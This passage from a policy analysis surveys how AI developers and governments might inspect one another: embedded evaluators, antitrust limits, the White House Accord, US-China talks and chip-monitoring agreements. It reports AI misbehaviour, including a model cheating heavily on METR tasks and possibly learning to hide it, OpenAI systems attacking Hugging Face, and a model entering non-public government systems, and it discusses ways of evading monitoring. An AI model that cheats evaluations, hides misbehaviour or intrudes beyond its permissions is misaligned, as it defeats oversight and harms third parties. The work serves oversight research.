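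Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often treaties use each kind of inspector, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and new or existing institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more parties, institutions supplied them in 47.4% of cases.

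The only whole numbers that fit these percentages and add up to 99 are 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, three of them with institutional inspectors, and 38 in larger treaties, 18 of them with institutional inspectors. So even in the larger treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms (20 of 38) had no institutional inspectors. Open Skies is therefore not unusual in letting its members inspect each other, although it is unusual in how many members it has.

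Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspected each other. The IAEA keeps cameras and seals in place at nuclear sites, and the nuclear test ban organisation has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

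The data support this only weakly. If the numbers above are right, the comparison rests on 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors. The use of cameras may also depend more on a treaty's subject than on who inspects, since nuclear material can sit in one vault for years. The percentages count mechanisms, so a treaty with ten of them counts ten times as much as a treaty with one, and they show what negotiators chose rather than what worked. All the parties were also states. The reasoning behind the case is stronger than the data. Two parties can organise visits between themselves, but hundreds would struggle to, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

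### How mutual inspection grows

If each of n parties inspects every other party, n(n − 1) inspections are needed. A common body can visit each party once, which takes only n inspections.

| Parties | Pairs | Inspections, if each party inspects every other once a year | Inspections by a common body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| 30 | 435 | 870 | 30 |

Open Skies never had to operate at full scale. Its 32 members make 496 pairs, so one flight a year in each direction would have meant 992 flights annually. Members flew about 1,500 in nearly 18 years, or roughly 85 a year, because most pairs of members didn't fly over each other.

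There are far fewer leading AI developers than that. Suppose six of them agree to inspect each other, and each evaluation occupies four people for six weeks. The 30 evaluations would take 720 person-weeks, compared with 144 if a common body evaluated each developer once. But some of the extra work is useful. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault, and the teams work independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five rival teams finds it. The real figure would be lower, because developers use similar methods and tend to miss similar things. Still, the extra work is a much weaker argument against mutual inspection among six companies than among 30 governments.

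### What rivals are good at, and what they want

Rival developers already employ the people who know how to test an advanced model and own the chips needed for the tests. An independent inspectorate would have to hire those people away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of an IAEA or OPCW inspector at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced inspectors.

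Rivals hoping to win customers have a reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. However, two developers that report on each other every year can both gain by being lenient. Suppose a harsh report leaves its subject 10 units worse off and its author 3 units better off. If both write harsh reports, each ends up 7 units worse off, so both do better by writing mild ones, which they can do without discussing it.

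Rotating the inspections would make this kind of deal harder. If A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, then B can't repay A for a mild report by writing one in return. They could still collude, but three companies would have to agree instead of two. The drawback is that A would no longer inspect C, which may be the rival that worries it most.

Copying is the hardest of these problems to prevent by design, as a recent assessment of Anthropic illustrates. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, spent much of the autumn of 2026 inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic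 wouldn't let rivals read that evidence in a published report, it is very unlikely to let their engineers collect it in person.

### Antitrust law

Rival companies also face a legal limit that rival states do not. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict what they sell. It can also penalise them for sharing commercially sensitive information if that weakens competition.

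Mutual inspection could break either rule. If six developers agree that none will release a model until the others have tested it, each gains some power to delay a competitor's product. Even without such an agreement, a team that tests an unreleased model learns roughly how good it is and when it will probably go on sale. A company that knows this might put off a price cut.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views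 of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit concerns public statements about pace, not safety tests, so it doesn't show that a cross-evaluation is illegal. Tests of models already on sale, like those OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, seem fairly safe legally because any customer can run something similar. Guidance could probably settle which findings about unreleased models rivals may exchange. But companies would be rash to sign a binding promise to delay releases without a law permitting it.

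An outside inspector reduces the risk because the competitors never see each other's data, but it doesn't eliminate it. An inspector that passed one developer's release plans to another would do the same harm as a direct exchange, and so would an agreement among competitors to obey an inspector that could block their products.

### Outside testing before September 2026

Developers had been bringing in outside testers for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including hacking ability, scheming and help with laboratory biology. The testers usually worked from their own offices, through an API.

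An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little that arrangement could settle. METR (2026) had API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version and to the model's unedited reasoning. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

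| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour in internal use and told METR about it. But METR wrote that if the next model misbehaved less, it might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour better, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could also have legally blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

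Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses an accident to make a similar case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the model was finished, so testers who saw only the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. A tester with an API account can't see that.

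### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic's offices. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and calls for government action were growing. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could also publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman and Elon Musk supported the plan within hours, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

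Ough suggests that the pledge may last because it could keep legislators away, though that incentive holds only while legislation is a threat. But Ough also recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and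 model architecture.

METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they stayed until 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on computing, headcount and AI use. The work took about 28 person-weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

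That estimate is a good argument for the method, because questioning a finished model could not have shown how quickly the company was producing the next one. A rival or a government might care more about that speed than about any single model's test scores.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks, but this makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for the regulator and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

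Anthropic has also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to pay 800 evaluators $500,000 each. So the industry can afford good inspectors, but as Anthropic acknowledges, it has no settled way of paying them that keeps them independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. METR avoids part of this problem by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, as it says in *How we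 recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI set out its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. It had chosen four organisations, with a different job for each.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
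| METR: two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then the quality of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests and transcripts |
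| Goodfire: a team that studies the inside of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so it is a sensible subject for METR's assessment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that single run. There was only a preliminary agreement for the second assessment, which would cover the monitors.

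Goodfire is hardly an inspector, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the job to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it as a check on OpenAI.

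Transluce explains its terms in the most detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

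### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce says that its own access does not meet this standard, and critics say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An assessor who can't use Slack and can talk only to approved staff has much less access than an employee.

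The rule on conversations seems the more damaging of the two. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An engineer who thinks a manager is ignoring a dangerous result probably won't raise it on those terms. Outside assessors particularly need such people, because assessors can only ask for records they know exist.

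OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. This reply has some merit, because a small team with six weeks could not use everything an employee can open, and outsiders with wide access are a security risk. Anthropic agrees that standards are lacking, but it had given METR broader access a month earlier, so the missing standards can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's narrower access.

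Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the promise it made to the White House but not the one Altman made on 12 September. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions only the first. His reading seems fair, though OpenAI could still keep the second if the 2027 assessments are as broad as Transluce hopes.

From a rival's point of view, the programmes have a more basic weakness, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own assessors and negotiated the questions with them. Host states under Open Skies did not have that much control. The nearest thing to a common inspector is METR, which has worked inside Anthropic and now has an agreement with OpenAI. If METR could ask both companies the same questions and get comparable records, each could learn something about the other without seeing its secrets. Neither company has announced such a plan, and each might worry that METR's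 staff would take knowledge of its work to the other.

### The White House Accord and a standards body

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The original text gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in December:

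- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive no report for two years and still have met the deadline. But the Accord commits companies that had not announced embedded evaluators in September, and a government that has published a deadline will be embarrassed if they all miss it.

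The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would go further and require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports it. A legal duty would prevent a developer from ending the visits when the findings became awkward. It would also protect developers that admit inspectors, because competitors could no longer save money by refusing them.

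Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms, which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. An AI version could assign inspectors, so that developers no longer chose their own, and test every model the same way. Federal supervision would probably also help with antitrust law.

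Developers that pay for a body and sit on its board may still keep its tests easy. Chinese companies would also have little reason to trust a US-led body with their unreleased models, and Musk wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part when he repeated his call for rivals to test each other. Rival testing at least gives a Chinese company the same rights as an American one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead start from an international treaty and model the organisation on the OPCW, partly because the OPCW has experience working with private industry.

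Someone has to act on the results, whoever does the inspecting. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring, a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed test, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Apollo Research raises a similar concern about its own work, warning in its principles for embedded evaluations that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

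### Rivals write the tests, a neutral body runs them

Developers could have rivals write the tests and a neutral body run them. Rivals are most useful for inventing difficult tests, but they are most dangerous when they see the tested model's answers.

Suppose six developers each give such a body 50 tasks. Each model is then tested on 250 tasks from its rivals, and its developer can't train for them because it hasn't seen them. The body needs six access agreements, one with each company, while direct inspection between rivals would need one for each of the 15 pairs. The rivals receive scores and a description of any serious fault, but not the transcripts, which they could copy.

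The body could also catch some exaggeration. If one model fails 40 of the 50 tasks from a rival, the body can check how the other four developers' models did. If they also failed about 40, the tasks are probably unfair or very hard. If they failed five, something is probably wrong with the first model. The body should ignore the test writer's own score, since that company could have trained its model on the answers.

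Fixed tasks can't replace a skilled investigator, who chooses each question based on the last answer. Rivals could supply automated investigators as well, and the body could run them on its own computers after checking that they sent nothing out. This would take more trust and work, and the body would need staff skilled enough to notice when an investigator was using the wrong settings for an unfamiliar model.

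Embedded assessors could also work partly for the host's rivals. Each rival could ask the team inside a competitor two questions a year, such as whether the company had used a model internally before testing it for hacking ability. A lawyer could check each question for antitrust problems before the team answered yes, no or unable to tell. The rivals and the host could choose the team together from a shared list, with each side free to strike out a few names. If all the developers paid into one fund, no team would depend financially on the company it was inspecting. The host would still control the building and the records.

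## Inspection between governments

Allied governments were the first to test advanced AI models together. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that study such models, evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release. They examined its abilities in hacking, biology and software development and compared it with several existing models. In the American hacking tests, o1 solved some cryptography challenges that none of the others could. Each institute ran its own tests, and OpenAI received the findings before releasing the model.

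Only OpenAI opened anything to inspection, and British officials saw just what the company agreed to show them. American officials learned nothing about British computing. Neither government had been worried about the other's models.

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of such institutes. In their first joint exercise, they tested one of Meta's Llama models on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a document. Anyone could download that model's weights, so no company had to grant access. Exercises in 2025 covered more languages and then AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

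The members were mostly studying their own methods. Suppose one institute finds that a model solves 40% of a set of tasks and another finds that it solves 55%. Until they know why the scores differ, neither could use such a score to support an accusation against a rival. Allies can easily investigate the difference using a model that contains no secrets.

By the start of 2026, the network had a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain was its coordinator. The American think tank IFP wants countries with such institutes to work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements, and on guidelines for AI that automates AI research. That would bring them closer to inspection. The members, which do not include China, currently test companies' models together, but none has a right to enter another's laboratories or data centres.

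### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Inspection would matter much more between the United States and China, which build the most advanced models and don't trust each other. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes this answer as a reason to work on verification.

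After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their chip export controls out of the proposal. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, according to a Chinese official quoted in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the leaders agreed to hold the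 next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Global Times, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

The two governments described this agreement differently. Beijing's summary, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), mentioned preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the administration's preferred name for the technology. Bessent also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models, which the Chinese summary didn't list. Lonergan adds that China worries about what AI could do to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so the two delegations may define a safety risk differently.

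By 17 November, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a date for the November round. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also hadn't said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an event like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument the article summarises, warns that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

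Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. It was their third meeting of the year, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

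None of this gives either country a right to inspect the other. Lonergan notes that the September agreements include no verification or enforcement, and she classes them as confidence-building. Open Skies was also mainly a confidence-building treaty, but its members could observe one another's territory directly. The incident channel will carry only what each government chooses to report.

The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check. A missile launched by an officer looks the same from outside as one launched by a program, and an officer who approves each of a program's suggestions within two seconds is only formally involved. Inspectors would have to watch the other side's command system at work to find out how much the officer decides, which no military would allow.

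### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) considers how the two countries might go further. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published the paper on 24 November. Its 12 authors include American, Chinese and European researchers. The paper starts by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague, for instance, but inspectors could check a promise to test every model above a certain size for hacking ability before using it.

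They then discuss three approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They regard the three as complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. Other researchers' work on mechanisms of each kind suggests roughly the following division.

| Approach | What gets checked | Who checks | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Whether developers test their models, follow safety rules and report honestly | Regulators, auditors and employees who report wrongdoing | In use within countries, but not between rivals |
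| Proof | Which model ran, what it did and how it scored | The other side, with cryptography | Works in small and commercial cases, but untested against a hostile state |
| Infrastructure | Where the chips are, who uses them and for what | Governments, chip exporters and auditors | Site visits and some location checks are possible soon; most monitors inside data centres are prototypes or designs |

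The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the European Union, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI safety, and that developers must report on what their systems can do. China requires developers to register their models and have them tested. The paper adds that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks, and it recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

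Each government oversees its own companies. An American official has only the Chinese government's word that its regulator did its job, and the regulator may have no authority over a military laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assumes that each country enforces the rules effectively at home and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. One modest solution would be to let each country choose a few of the other's audits each year and send observers, much as a country being overflown under the Open Skies Treaty puts monitors on the foreign aircraft.

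Technical proof could reduce the need for visiting inspectors. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, suggests that the two countries could use sealed computing to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Dong Ting makes a similar proposal from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong argues that developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. They could use cryptography to prove parts of these records to outsiders without revealing the model's weights. Dong also wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat.

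Writers in both countries favour the same tool, which is encouraging, but the two governments would still have to agree on the hardware. China has little reason to trust American chips, and the Americans will soon have the same problem with Chinese ones. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to develop their own. A proof system would therefore have to work on chips from both countries, or on a separate device that both had examined.

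*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. They would establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer or renter is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The Commerce Department's export bureau, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks.

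Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement, but the checks would need substantial changes. Export checks run in one direction, from the seller to the buyer. They don't cover chips that China makes for itself, and they don't let China inspect the much larger number of chips in American data centres. A reciprocal agreement would have to count all of these, so American companies would have to accept inspection of chips they never exported.

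Inspectors also need to find data centres that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* uses about 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of site that inspectors could detect. (The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) That figure comes from a single analysis, which doesn't establish how small a site must be to escape notice, and researchers have done little work on sites that a government tries hard to hide.

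A somewhat smaller secret data centre could still complete a forbidden training run. With 9,000 of these chips running without a break, it would provide about 6.5 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and finish a run of 30 million chip-hours in a little under five months. An agreement that relied on finding buildings would need a second way to detect the run, such as records of chip sales or a tip from someone who worked at the site.

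Baker and colleagues make this argument for monitoring in general. They describe six layers of checks, including security features in the chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If three layers each had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, there would be a 78% chance that at least one caught it. But the layers might not be independent, because a government that had corrupted a data centre's staff could probably also tamper with the devices the staff looked after.

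### Declaring large training runs

Mark Daley works through a specific agreement between the United States and China, and deliberately chooses a demanding one. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a fixed amount of computing on the types of chip the agreement covered. A run above that threshold would be legal only if it was declared and monitored. The agreement would work roughly as follows:

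1. Each country passes a law that makes its AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres keep records of chip use that are hard to falsify.
2. A technical secretariat run by both countries receives the records, or reports based on them, with their contents narrowly defined in advance.
3. The secretariat compares them with inventories of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If something doesn't fit, the secretariat asks for managed access, which is a visit under negotiated conditions that protect unrelated secrets.
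5. If a government has broken the rules, the consequences that both sides agreed on beforehand apply.

Suppose a cloud company owns 50,000 covered chips, which provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 35 million, which might be close enough. But if the chip inventory shows that the company bought 70,000 chips, another 14.4 million chip-hours a month are unaccounted for, and the secretariat has good reason to ask where the other 20,000 chips are. They could be in storage, in a declared data centre under another name, or in a secret one.

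The secretariat needs to know how much computing took place and whether any single run crossed the threshold, but not what the company was training or how. This information is still sensitive, so the parties would want the filterability that Daley asks for, so that each could check what the secretariat had learned.

Daley doesn't limit what either country may build. A company could train a model ten times larger than any before it, as long as it declared the run. This makes the agreement easier to accept than a cap. The agreement wouldn't stop either country from building something dangerous, but each government would get some warning of what the other was about to have.

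### How a country could get around it

The two countries can't run such an agreement alone, because Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other countries. If those countries stayed outside the agreement, a company could train models there without declaring it. Daley writes that any real arrangement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

A country could also avoid declaring a large training run by splitting it among companies. If the threshold is 30 million chip-hours, five companies could each use 8 million, for a total of 40 million, and combine the results. The secretariat could catch this only by recognizing that the five runs belonged together, perhaps from data passing between the sites or from staff who worked at more than one. A rule that counted related runs together would help, but the parties would have to define "related", and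 companies often share methods and software for innocent reasons.

Rules based on a list of covered chips have a similar weakness, because a company could train on chips that aren't on the list. The parties would have to update the list as new chips appeared, just as they would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Timing may be the most serious problem. If inspectors discover a training run only after the developer has finished it and copied the model, the agreement "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it.

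Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days. The operator reports its chip use once a month, and the secretariat takes three weeks to compare the report with its other evidence. The government then has two weeks to explain any discrepancy, and a visit takes four weeks to arrange. Inspectors arrive on day 93, three days after the run ends. If the chips instead produced records during training, as Daley wants, and the secretariat compared them automatically every day, the first alarm could come on day 2. Inspectors could then arrive on day 44, even if the government's response and the arrangements for the visit took as long as before.

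The run would continue while the two governments argued. An agreement could require the operator to pause until inspectors had visited, but false alarms would then be expensive. If an hour on one chip costs $2, stopping 20,000 chips for those 42 days would cost about $40 million. Companies would press for a high standard of evidence before any pause, and a higher standard would let a real violator continue for longer. A shared fund that compensated companies for false alarms might make them more willing to accept early pauses.

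Inspectors who arrive late can't restore the earlier situation, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspection or suspending the two countries' access to each other's markets. These might deter a government from cheating, but they wouldn't remove the model.

Daley wants experts to test possible ways of cheating, in order to answer opponents who treat any remaining uncertainty as a reason to reject the agreement. The tests would have conditions fixed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent repetition and stated margins of error. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This seems more useful than more theoretical papers, since it would show which objections describe a workable way to cheat.

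### Testing the methods before a treaty

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested a method of monitoring nuclear tests. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. Soviet officials preferred to monitor tests with seismometers. American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and preferred to bury a cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The cable method was more intrusive than seismometers because it put foreign technicians near a live nuclear weapon.

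In the Joint Verification Experiments, each country invited the other's scientists to measure one of its explosions, in Nevada that August and in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Scientists used both methods at both sites and compared the results. Two years later, the governments signed new monitoring rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force.

The experiments gave the negotiators shared measurements to argue about, though they could not have settled whether either side wanted a treaty. They also showed each government what hosting the other's technicians at its test site was like before it had to accept such visits permanently.

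The Group of Scientific Experts took much longer. It began work in Geneva in 1976, when a ban on all nuclear tests still seemed remote, and brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They designed a worldwide network for detecting explosions and tried out parts of it in 1984 and 1991. Diplomats could therefore use existing methods when they began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating.

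Daley thinks AI needs something similar but much faster. He suggests short rounds of testing that the parties can revise, beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each monitoring system could detect, how quickly it gave warning and what else it revealed.

An AI version of the 1988 experiments wouldn't need an advanced model. Each country could set aside a small data centre with older chips and run a mixture of jobs there, some of them above a scaled-down threshold. The other country's experts would try to identify those jobs using only the agreed monitors, then report everything else they had learned. The hosts could use that report to judge how much the monitors revealed.

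The experiment would need a fair number of violations, though. If the monitors caught ten out of ten, their true detection rate could still be as low as about 74% at 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). If they caught 60 out of 60, the rate would be at least 95% at the same confidence level. Running 60 violations is realistic because small training jobs are cheap, whereas nobody in 1988 could have repeated a nuclear explosion 60 times.

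*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Ankit Panda, who writes about nuclear weapons, and James McKeon, argues that researchers should prepare the technical work now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely. They think specialists in nuclear and AI verification should talk more, and they propose an expert verification exchange. Experience with nuclear verification would be particularly useful for the tedious work of defining terms. For example, an AI agreement would have to define exactly what counts as a training run, including whether a company that stops for a week and resumes from a checkpoint has started a second one.

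Rivals can probably cooperate more safely on monitoring research than on most other AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research areas by how far cooperation could spread dangerous abilities, expose secrets or create opportunities for harm, and concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable. A better device for monitoring chips doesn't make anyone's model more capable, though engineers who know exactly how it works may also know how to fool it.

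### Safety work in parallel

Some experts think negotiations over inspection are premature. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does, and that the two countries share information that helps both.

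The United States and China could discuss how to test whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. Some of this is risky, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone create it. Sheehan would share a technique if it improved safety much more than capability. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example. These percentages are illustrative, since researchers have no agreed way to measure safety or capability. The United States has more experience with technical safety research, and China has more with regulation, including four years of detailed AI rules.

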